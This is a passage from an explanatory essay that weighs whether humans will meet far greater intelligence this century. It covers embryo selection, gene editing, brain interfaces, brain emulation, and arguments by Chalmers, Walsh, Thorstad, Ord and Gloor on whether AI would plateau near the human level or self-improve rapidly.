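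Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing score in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random, simulated each pair's embryos, and predicted the embryos' IQs. The score explained 4.3% of the differences in IQ, and choosing the highest-scoring embryo gained about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. They calculated that a score explaining four times as much would double the gain with ten embryos to about 6 points. If the new estimate is right, this has roughly happened.

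An average gain is also no guarantee for any particular couple. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who choose the best of ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the differences in IQ. Their child would have an expected IQ of about 106, but a one in four chance of falling below 100. For height, the researchers could check 28 real families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of them, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

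The new estimate may be too high. The score was developed as part of a commercial product and its full method is secret, so outsiders can't verify how well it predicts, although a weaker score built from public data showed a similar pattern. The estimate also relies on a value of *r* that was raised to correct for the unreliability of short intelligence tests. Without that correction, *r* would be about 0.36 and the gain from ten embryos would be just under 6 points.

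A larger dispute is over how much of a score's predictive power comes from differences between families, which are useless for choosing between siblings. The new paper attributes only about 12% of the effect to them. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, a summary of another recent study, puts the share at about half. If half of the new score's effect disappeared within families, choosing among ten embryos would add about 4 points. The scores also work less well outside the European populations that supplied most of the data. The new score kept only 66% of its effect among African Americans.

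Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026 that Nucleus, an American startup, projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. This is about double the gain calculated above, but it may be the gap between the best and worst embryos. The highest and lowest of ten random draws are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, so with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, that gap would be about 15 points. If Nucleus means that gap, parents who chose the top embryo instead of a random one would gain only about half of it.

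Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain from choosing among ten embryos at 6 points and notes that one person's scores on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Parents might never notice a gain that small in their own child, but it would still show in the average score of many children, because testing errors cancel out over a large group and a genetic advantage would not.

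Couples would get less than the formula suggests. Some embryos don't survive freezing or fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, found that such losses and the small number of eggs reduced the gain from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7 with the scores available in 2016. Parents also care about health, and most don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, according to *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of the testing company Herasight.

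Better scores and more embryos would help, but the gain from a single round of selection would still be small. Even in the most optimistic column of the table, the best of 1,000 embryos would have an expected IQ of 124, which about one person in 19 already exceeds.

### Many generations in a laboratory

The gains could add up if people selected again in every generation, but ten human generations take about 250 years. Shulman described a way to compress them in 2009, which he and Bostrom later developed as iterated embryo selection:

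1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, within six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

In iterated embryo selection, nobody is born until the last round, so ten rounds would take only about five years. If every round added the 11.5 IQ points that Shulman and Bostrom calculated for selecting from ten embryos, the total gain would be 115 points. The true gain would be smaller, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on, and the genetic score becomes less accurate as the embryos' genomes move away from those of the people researchers studied. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations, each worth 15 IQ points.

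The main obstacle is making human sperm and eggs in the laboratory. Researchers have bred mice from laboratory-made eggs since 2012, but human cells are harder to work with. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs from skin cells. After fertilisation, only about 9% developed into six-day-old embryos, and these had abnormal chromosomes. Iterated selection would need a process that worked reliably many times in a row. A decade ago, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* roughly estimated that this was more than ten years away, possibly several decades, and that the first embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

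Inbreeding would be another problem. Crossing close relatives for ten rounds would bring together harmful variants that do no damage in a single copy. Scientists could start with many donors to limit this, but then a couple who raised the child would have little or no genetic connection to it. Sparrow (2013) called the technique "in vitro eugenics" because it would amount to deliberately breeding human beings.

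### Why the genes of living people don't show the limit

Repeated selection can raise intelligence beyond today's range only if much better genomes are possible. The argument that such genomes are possible starts from additive variance, the part of the variation between people due to genetic effects that add together.

Imagine that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence. Each has a helpful and an unhelpful version, equally common, and every helpful version adds the same amount. Everyone has two copies of each place, or 20,000 in total. The average person then has 10,000 helpful copies, with a standard deviation of about 71. Someone five standard deviations above average, about one person in 3.5 million, has roughly 10,350 helpful copies, so 48% of their copies are still unhelpful.

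Conceiving a child is like tossing thousands of coins, and nobody ever gets close to all heads. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay on genetic enhancement, uses the same comparison to explain why just making more embryos helps so little. In the imaginary genome, a person with 10,710 helpful copies would be ten standard deviations above average, though that is only 53.5% of the total, compared with the average of 50%. If these variants account for half of the differences in IQ, that person would gain about 106 points. The chance of this happening naturally is so small that no such person has ever lived.

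Animal breeding shows that selection can move a trait far beyond its original range. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and his collaborators at the University of Alberta gave the same feed to a breed of chicken from 1957 and one from 2005. After eight weeks, the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one weighed 4.2. But fast-growing chickens suffer from leg and heart problems. Intelligence may also be much harder to increase than weight.

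The main objection is that nobody knows whether the effects of genetic variants keep adding up outside the observed range. A gardener who finds that each extra litre of water makes a plant a centimetre taller can't conclude that a thousand litres would make it ten metres taller. Polygenic scores are based on people with mostly ordinary genomes. A variant that helps such a person might do nothing, or cause harm, in someone who has hundreds of extra variants with a similar effect. Some variants may also help only by shifting a trade-off, making the brain better in one way and worse in another.

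Side effects are already a concern within the normal range of intelligence. Carmi Lab notes that genetic tendencies towards a higher IQ overlap with those towards autism and anorexia. The 2026 paper found no substantial harm of this kind from its score, and slightly lower rates of some diseases. Those findings are reassuring about a gain of 7 points but provide little evidence about the safety of a gain of 100.

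It isn't clear what a gain of 100 IQ points would mean, because IQ tests rank people and then convert the ranks to a bell curve. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 80 billion, roughly ten times the number of people alive, so no test could measure it. The additive argument makes it plausible that humans could be much more intelligent than anyone now living, but we can't infer from it how they would think or which problems they could solve.

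### Rewriting genes

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors already have, but editing could add any variant, without many rounds of breeding. The best-known tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell changes the sequence there as it repairs the cut. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, targeting a single gene in an attempt to protect them from HIV.

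In early studies, the common gene variants with the largest effects seemed to add about half an IQ point per copy. At that rate, raising someone's IQ by 100 points would take 200 successful edits, and the real number would be much higher because most variants have less effect. Every edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* judged that editing could not yet handle more than a few changes at once.

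Before editing genes to raise intelligence, researchers would also have to find out which variants cause differences in it. Neighbouring pieces of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant can predict intelligence merely because it lies next to one that affects it. This doesn't matter when choosing between whole embryos, but editing only the neighbouring variant would have no effect on intelligence.

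"Spell-checking" is a variation on this idea. Everybody carries rare mutations, many of them slightly harmful, and gene editing could replace them with the usual versions. *SRG 4*, part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes both this and iterated selection as particularly interesting possibilities. It also reports Bostrom's view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

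Whether anyone should try is a separate question. The child can't consent to the edits and would pass them on to any descendants. Making hundreds of edits in a person for the first time would be an experiment that nobody could undo. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already paying for a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Eugenics led to forced sterilisation and mass murder, which is a further reason for caution. These objections may delay or prevent genetic enhancement, but they are not evidence that a far more intelligent human is impossible.

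### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a machine. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first volunteer, a paralysed man named Noland Arbaugh, could control a cursor at 8 bits per second. In 2023 a team at Stanford University enabled a woman who had lost her speech to produce 62 words a minute by trying to talk. Her rate was about 5 bits per second, calculated by the method that gives a fast typist 10.

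These are remarkable results for people who can't move or speak, but neither rate is higher than a healthy person's. If thought runs at about 10 bits per second, as Zheng and Meister argue, a better connection would not make it much faster. Faster input to the brain would not help much either, since the eyes already take in far more than anyone can use. *SRG 4* gives Bostrom's conclusion that interfaces seem unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because surgery has serious health risks.

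An implant that did the reasoning itself would avoid this limit, but the person could get most of the benefit by reading a computer's answers on a screen.

### Copying a brain

A whole brain emulation would at first surpass the person it copied only by running faster and in many copies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate their style well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have to reproduce the processes that caused the person to remember the event or to have no memory of it.

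To build one, scientists first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They then preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph the slices to trace every connection between neurons, which produces a map called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model that fits both the map and the recordings. The maps have improved quickly.

| | Neurons | Progress on the map |
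|---|---|---|
| **Roundworm** (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete in 1986 |
| **Adult fruit fly** | About 140,000 | Several complete brains |
| **Mouse** | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre published in 2025, about 1/500 of the brain |
| **Human** | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre published in 2024, about a millionth of the brain |

In 2024, a team including Philip Shiu, who also worked on the 2025 report, used the fly map to build a simple model of the fly's whole brain. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to the taste of sugar and which make the fly extend its mouthparts to eat.

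Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the roundworm to $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, largely because AI programs now trace most of the connections. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than fish neurons. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

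An emulation also needs more than a map. A map shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly they affect each other or how they respond to hormones and other chemical signals. Scientists can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, but they have never recorded every pulse from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain, not even a worm's. Forty years after scientists mapped the worm's neurons, models reproduce some of its behaviours but not the whole animal.

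Computing power is a smaller problem. Researchers have already simulated almost as many neurons as a human brain has, in very simplified form. They lack the data to make such a model behave like a particular brain, and nobody knows how much biological detail is necessary. Neurons and connections might be enough, or the model might have to include individual proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend answering this first in worms, fish and flies. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so progress could speed up greatly if the field attracted more money and researchers.

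### How soon each method could work

The dates below are rough guesses. They assume that somebody pays for the research and that at least one country permits it.

| Method | Possible gain | Earliest plausible date | Wait for a child to grow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection among ten embryos** | About 4 to 7 IQ points | Available now; adults from the late 2040s | One generation |
| **Repeated selection** | Perhaps 100 points, if effects keep adding up | Births around 2040; adults in the 2060s | One generation after the final round |
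| **Editing hundreds of variants** | Similar in principle | Births in the 2040s; adults in the late 2060s | One generation |
| **Brain-computer interface** | None yet for a healthy person | Unknown | None |
| **Whole brain emulation** | Speed and copies, with no better thinking at first | The 2040s, if progress speeds up greatly | None |

The date for emulation is especially uncertain. The cost of mapping a neuron fell about 165-fold in the 39 years after the worm's map. If it kept falling at that average rate, mapping a human brain would not cost as little as $1 billion until the 2090s. AI and new kinds of microscope could bring that forward by decades, but a working emulation would require more than a map.

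Childhood slows the genetic methods, and money can't remove that delay. A person born in 2040 with an unusual genome would be 25 in 2065, and only then could others judge their ability as a scientist. Careful researchers would want to see how a modest change turned out before trying a larger one. If the first births came in 2040 and each attempt took 25 years, they could see the adult results of at most two successive attempts before 2100. Less cautious researchers could go straight to an extreme genome, but they would have little idea whether the child would be a genius or very sick.

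## Would machines stop at about the human level?

A company can train and test a new AI model within months, so machines could go through dozens of generations while one genetically enhanced child grew up. But even if a higher level of intelligence is physically possible, engineers might find that their methods take machines only to roughly the human level.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that machines are unlikely to stop there. He distinguishes three levels:

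- **AI** is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++** is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).

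It follows that there will be AI++, unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a war or a ban that keeps people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, so a close enough simulation of one should behave as the brain does. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves only through extraordinary luck, intelligent observers will still find that it evolved on their planet, so our existence is little evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. Chalmers accepted in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, that such doubts weaken the argument from evolution, and he relied mainly on brain simulation.

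Anyone who expects machines to stop at the human level has to deny the extension premise. Chalmers defends the premise by calling a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve the method to make more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because once a copy behaves just like the original person, a more exact copy will be no more intelligent. Machine learning is different because engineers can make more intelligent systems by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer.

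Chalmers mentions several reasons machines might stop at about the human level. Human intelligence might be the highest possible, or we might be able to build minds as intelligent as ours but no more intelligent. Human intelligence might also be a local peak, where every small change makes it worse even though a very different design could surpass it. Evolution would be stuck there, but a designer who recognized a better approach could start again with it. Chalmers doesn't think he can rule these possibilities out, but he finds none of them very plausible.

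The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied, correctly, that the extension premise requires only a small, finite improvement. But a machine slightly better than the best human would count as AI+ without being an advanced intelligence, which has to be far beyond us. Showing that machines would get that far also requires the amplification premise.

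The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines were 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the machine that started the series. If the gain instead halved with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind.

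He also shows that the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. If better programmers can create still better programmers, programming ability could grow enormously, and any ability that depended on it would grow too. But this leaves open which abilities those are, so a machine that had become a vastly better programmer might be no wiser about people.

### Learning from human examples

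The best reason to expect AI to plateau near the human level is that current systems learn so much from us. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. This training rewards it for writing what a person would have written, including the mistakes, so a model that perfectly imitated average students would write average essays.

A learner can still surpass its teachers if they make different mistakes. If three doctors each diagnose a disease correctly 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. A program trained on thousands of doctors' diagnoses can learn to agree with the majority and so do better than any one of them. But if the doctors all make the same mistake, the program will learn it too.

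Engineers now add a later stage of training that depends much less on human examples. A model tries a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether or not a person could have found it, so this method has no built-in limit at the human level. AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way, by playing against itself.

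Many kinds of work have no such check. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on checkable answers, and that performance may plateau where there are none. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a peace plan is wise. Developers could ask people to rate a model's plans, but raters can't reliably reward merits they don't recognise. Developers could also wait for real results, but these might take years and would be hard to interpret.

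People can often recognise better work than they could produce, so a plateau set by human raters would probably lie somewhat above the raters' own ability, though perhaps not far above. Ord thinks that even unlimited computing power might not make systems of the current kind better than people at everything. This is a plausible account of how machines could become far better than people at mathematics and programming while staying near the human level in other fields.

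### Walsh's case for a slowdown

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) gave six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He expected machines to surpass people within a few decades, but thought humans might have to program much of the improvement "painfully ourselves". Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near*, though he had made similar points against runaway growth.

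Walsh argues that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy suggests that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decently, but admits that this is speculation until somebody can test it on a simulated dog. Walsh's argument is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce superintelligence, but a weaker reply to Chalmers, because engineers can change a machine's program as well as its speed.

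Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a tipping point beyond which growth takes off. He argues that Copernicus showed the Earth is not the centre of the universe and Darwin showed we are closely related to apes, so we should hesitate to assume our own intelligence is special. But if the human level isn't special, progress is also unlikely to stop there.

Walsh puts more weight on the difference between doing a task well and getting better at improving. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't helped them improve deep learning, the method that produced them. Human researchers had improved it. People also find it far easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners in general. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence would by definition be better than us at AI research too. That is true, but it doesn't explain how machines would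 become superintelligent.

Human researchers don't need to be as intelligent as the machines they build. The best chess programs, for example, would beat the people who wrote them. Dependence on human researchers is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress than a halt at the human level, although progress could become so slow that the difference would hardly matter.

Diminishing returns could stop machines at about the human level. Walsh points out that if each gain were half the size of the last, a machine could improve itself forever and never become more than twice as intelligent. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Here is how the two patterns compare with steady gains for a machine that starts at a level of 1.

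| Number of improvements | Each gain half the last (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 …) | Yampolskiy's series (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 …) | Every gain 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 501 |

Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but his series grows so slowly that it gives little practical support for expecting an explosion. If each improvement took six months, the machine would need 500 years to reach 7.5. He also suggests, more usefully, that a more capable machine might find bigger improvements, in which case the gains wouldn't shrink.

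### Would a stop at our level be a coincidence?

Walsh accepts that human intelligence may not be close to any limit, but sees little reason to think the limits must be far above us. Complex systems can have limits that nobody would have predicted from their parts. For example, primates with larger brains live in larger groups, which suggests that a person can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Yampolskiy thinks the limits may be so distant that machines never come near them.

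The physicist Matthew Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, considers how machines could be capable of general intelligence but unable to go much beyond ours. One possibility is that for every activity where machines beat people, such as chess, there is another where people beat machines, such as perception. Fox observes that this idea gets harder to defend as machines overtake people in more fields. He also thinks it reflects a "very parochial view" of how intelligent a physical system can be, one that puts a mouse at one end of the scale and Einstein at the other.

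Fox's complaint can be turned into the same argument from coincidence that applies to physical limits, which is that a limit unrelated to humans is unlikely to lie just at our level. Walsh's uncertainty about the limits is compatible with this, because not knowing where a limit lies is a reason to spread our expectations over many levels, most of which are not close to ours.

Machines stopping at about the human level would be a coincidence only if nothing connected their limit to ours. But machines learn from human data and human ratings, so a plateau caused by either would not be a coincidence. Developers could escape such a plateau by finding another source of feedback, as they have in games and mathematics.

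### How long machines took to cross the human range

If the best human performance were a natural barrier, machines should have improved more slowly or stopped improving as they approached it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has compiled histories of how long machines took to go from the level of a beginner or ordinary person to that of the best people.

| Task | Part of the human range | Approximate time |
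|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | Beginner to better than the best human | 49 years |
| **Go** | Beginner to better than the best human | More than 30 years |
| **StarCraft** | Beginner to strong professional | 21 years |
| **Detecting diabetic eye disease** | Just below expert to expert | 10 years |
| **Sorting photographs (ImageNet)** | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Machines took decades to go from beginner to champion level at chess, so the gap between the two can be large even for a rapidly improving technology. This counts against Bostrom's expectation, which Walsh quotes, that machines and humans will be roughly matched only briefly. But machines took just three years to cross the human range in sorting photographs, and chess programs kept improving long after they had passed the best human players.

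These histories are biased because researchers can time a crossing only if a machine has completed it. Any task on which machines are stuck below the best people is therefore missing from the table. The examples also have clear scores, and one would least expect human judgement to cause a plateau on such tasks. The examples are good evidence that the human maximum is not a general barrier, but weak evidence about work that is hard to score.

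### Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion

Machines could get far beyond us more quickly if they took over the research that improves them. According to Ord, an AI system could design better chips, make training cheaper, find a training method that produces a more capable model, or rewrite the software that connects a model to its tools. Each improved system would then be better at finding the next improvement, which is the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion.

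In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that such a loop is unlikely to sustain the growth supporters of the hypothesis predict. He is willing to assume that machines will approach human intelligence, but doubts that their progress will then accelerate until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence.

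Thorstad's best objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18, so they had to spend far more on it. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't solve this, because the easy discoveries would still be gone.

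Bottlenecks are another problem. If machines made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. AI research includes slow physical work, such as building chip factories and power stations, and a single step that can't be sped up can delay everything else.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil.

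That last finding depends heavily on the scale. Ord explains that a steady rise in chess ratings is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has one. It estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. Ord notes that this length has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. But he warns that it could become infinite if a machine stopped making mistakes on a fairly narrow set of computer tasks, so it isn't a measure of general intelligence.

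Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that Alan Turing helped to design the computer while an average person designed nothing of importance, although their abilities differed relatively little. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much less able to design intelligent machines. This criticism seems right, because a single early success can't show that returns will stay as high over dozens of generations.

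Projections of rapid growth have failed before. In 1960, scientists fitted a curve to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite by 2026. The population this year is about eight billion, and the United Nations projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

These objections are much better reasons to doubt an explosion than to expect machines to stop at our level. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond what we know. World population is also projected to level off, but only at about seven times its size in 1900.

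### Ord's growth equation

Diminishing returns and self-improvement push in opposite directions, and a simple equation shows what happens when one outweighs the other. Ord starts from a model that economists often use:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

- ***A*** is some measure of the machines' ability.
- **d*A*/d*t*** is how fast that ability is growing.
- ***k*** is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- ***r*** determines how much greater ability speeds up further progress.

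When *r* is exactly 1, doubling the machines' ability doubles the speed of progress, which gives exponential growth. When *r* is below 1, doubling ability less than doubles the speed of progress, so the percentage gain shrinks every year. When *r* is above 1, the percentage gain rises, and ability approaches infinity at a definite date. The table shows how long growth would take if *A* started at 1 and *k* were 1 per year.

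| Ability compared with the start | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 times | 18 years | 4.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 61 years | 6.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 2 years |

The value of *r* depends on two effects. Suppose AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research output will less than double because some of them will duplicate one another's work, and ideas will also have become harder to find. If the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, *r* is above 1; otherwise, it is below 1. Thorstad's appeal to diminishing returns is in effect a prediction that *r* will fall below 1 and stay there. Even then, ability would keep growing, but more and more slowly, because the model has no ceiling.

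In this version of the model, *A* measures efficiency, so the number of AI researchers could explode while each stayed exactly as intelligent as a person. Ord therefore calls this a labour explosion. He expects that real AI researchers would also try to make their successors more intelligent, but nobody has modelled that well. A labour explosion alone could produce a collective superintelligence, but its members would not have better ideas than people do.

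Ord's main contribution is to account for the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. The equation treats progress as continuous, but a feedback loop works in steps, because somebody has to finish an improved system before it can help build the next one. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements fit into any period, so ability can't become infinite by a definite date, however large each improvement is.

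An old thought experiment by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff shows the difference this makes. In it, computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research that makes them faster. The next doubling takes two years, but because the computers then work twice as fast, the one after it takes a year, the next six months, and so on. After four years, they would be infinitely fast. If instead no doubling could take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, then after four years the computers would be only 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed would then keep doubling every month, which is still extremely rapid growth.

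Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Replacing the machines that print the finest chips can take decades, while developing a better way to train a model takes months. Software that gives a model better tools can improve in seconds, but those improvements would soon run out if the model stayed the same. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the improvement process, then settle into a fast exponential, and then level off.

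The mathematics doesn't determine how high that ceiling is. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether an explosion will happen, because returns might later improve or collapse. That supports Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example, but a few years of diminishing returns wouldn't prove that growth was about to stop either. Progress could be dangerously fast even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

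### How much AI research machines do

By late 2026, machines were doing a substantial part of AI research but far from all of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used as much as $23,000 worth, and that OpenAI still considers humans "central to AI development".

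These results weaken Walsh's point that learning systems don't improve the methods that produce them. AI systems now help improve those methods, though people still direct the work. A doubling in seven months also doesn't suggest that progress has stalled, although a percentage can't keep doubling for long.

The figures don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the tasks as delegated, and researchers probably delegate the ones they expect agents to manage. A task of two to four hours is also much smaller than a research project, which can take months and requires somebody to decide what is worth trying.

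Thorstad's point about bottlenecks would still apply even if agents did 46% of all the work instantly. People would do the remaining 54% at their usual speed, so research would be less than twice as fast. If agents did 90% of the work, research would be ten times as fast, and at 99% it would be a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last and hardest parts of the work, which may include the choices of direction that nobody knows how to score.

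## How likely are people to meet far greater intelligence this century?

People will probably meet an intelligence far beyond their own before 2100, and it will probably be a machine. Nothing known about brains or physics rules out such a mind, and there are several ways to make one. Companies are working hard on one of those ways and nothing is sure to stop them, though none of these points is certain.

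### Gloor's argument

Lukas Gloor set out the whole argument in his 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. It has three main steps:

1. Machines may well reach the human level this century. Gloor cites a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, whose median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050.
2. The human level is not the highest possible. Natural selection favoured intelligence only where it helped genes to spread, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had found the best design.
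3. Machines at the human level could help to improve themselves. Going far beyond us might then take less than a year, or it might take decades.

Gloor concludes that, even on highly conservative assumptions, there is a better than 15% chance that machines will surpass human intelligence this century.

He supports the second step by comparing animals with rockets. The peregrine falcon, the fastest animal, dives at about 240 miles an hour, and rockets have reached more than 36,000. Engineers who aimed for speed went 150 times faster than anything natural selection produced without that aim. The comparison shows that the best result evolution has produced is a poor guide to what is possible. It doesn't show how far intelligence could exceed ours, because intelligence is harder to engineer and to measure than speed.

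Gloor also argues that to be confident superintelligence will never exist, someone would have to believe that no improvement in software could close the gap between machines and people, and that nobody will ever copy a human brain into a computer. The second belief is necessary because a team of fast copies could take over the research. Gloor sees no good reason for great confidence in either belief, let alone both.

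This is a strong argument about whether superintelligence will ever exist, but a weaker one about whether it will exist this century. Gloor thought brain emulation might be possible well before 2100. But at the past rate of progress, mapping a human brain would remain too expensive until the 2090s, so emulation is a slow backup if ordinary AI research fails.

A long delay could also make the eventual change more sudden. Suppose AI software made no progress for 20 years while computers became 1,000 times more powerful. The first human-level program could then run 1,000 times as fast, or in 1,000 times as many copies, as it could have at the start of the delay. Slow progress in the 2030s and 2040s would therefore not guarantee slow progress after 2050.

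### Combining the routes

There are three main ways to create a far greater intelligence: building a machine, changing human genes and emulating a brain. If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is one minus the product of the chances that each fails:

P = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *e*)

- ***m*** is the chance that machines get far beyond us by 2100.
- ***g*** is the chance that genetic enhancement does.
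- ***e*** is the chance that brain emulation does.

If the machine route had a 0.6 chance of success, and the genetic and emulation routes had chances of 0.1 and 0.05 (all invented values), the probability that all three fail would be 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.342. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be about 0.66. The genetic and emulation routes together add only about 6 percentage points to the machine route's chance, and they would add less if that chance were higher.

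| Chance for machines alone | Chance for all three routes | Added by the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.316 | 0.116 |
| 0.60 | 0.658 | 0.058 |
| 0.90 | 0.915 | 0.015 |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.001 |

The three routes are not independent. A nuclear war could end research on all of them. Success with machines would make brain emulation easier, since AI programs already trace most of the connections in brain maps. It would also remove much of the reason to try the other routes, because few parents would risk hundreds of genetic edits to produce a great scientist if a machine could already do the science.

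With these numbers, the total must lie between 0.60 and 0.75, however the routes affect each other. It would be 0.60 if the other two routes worked only in futures where machines also worked, and 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.75 if no two routes ever worked in the same future. A mistake in the figure for machines could change the total far more. If the right figure were 0.2, the total could not exceed 0.35.

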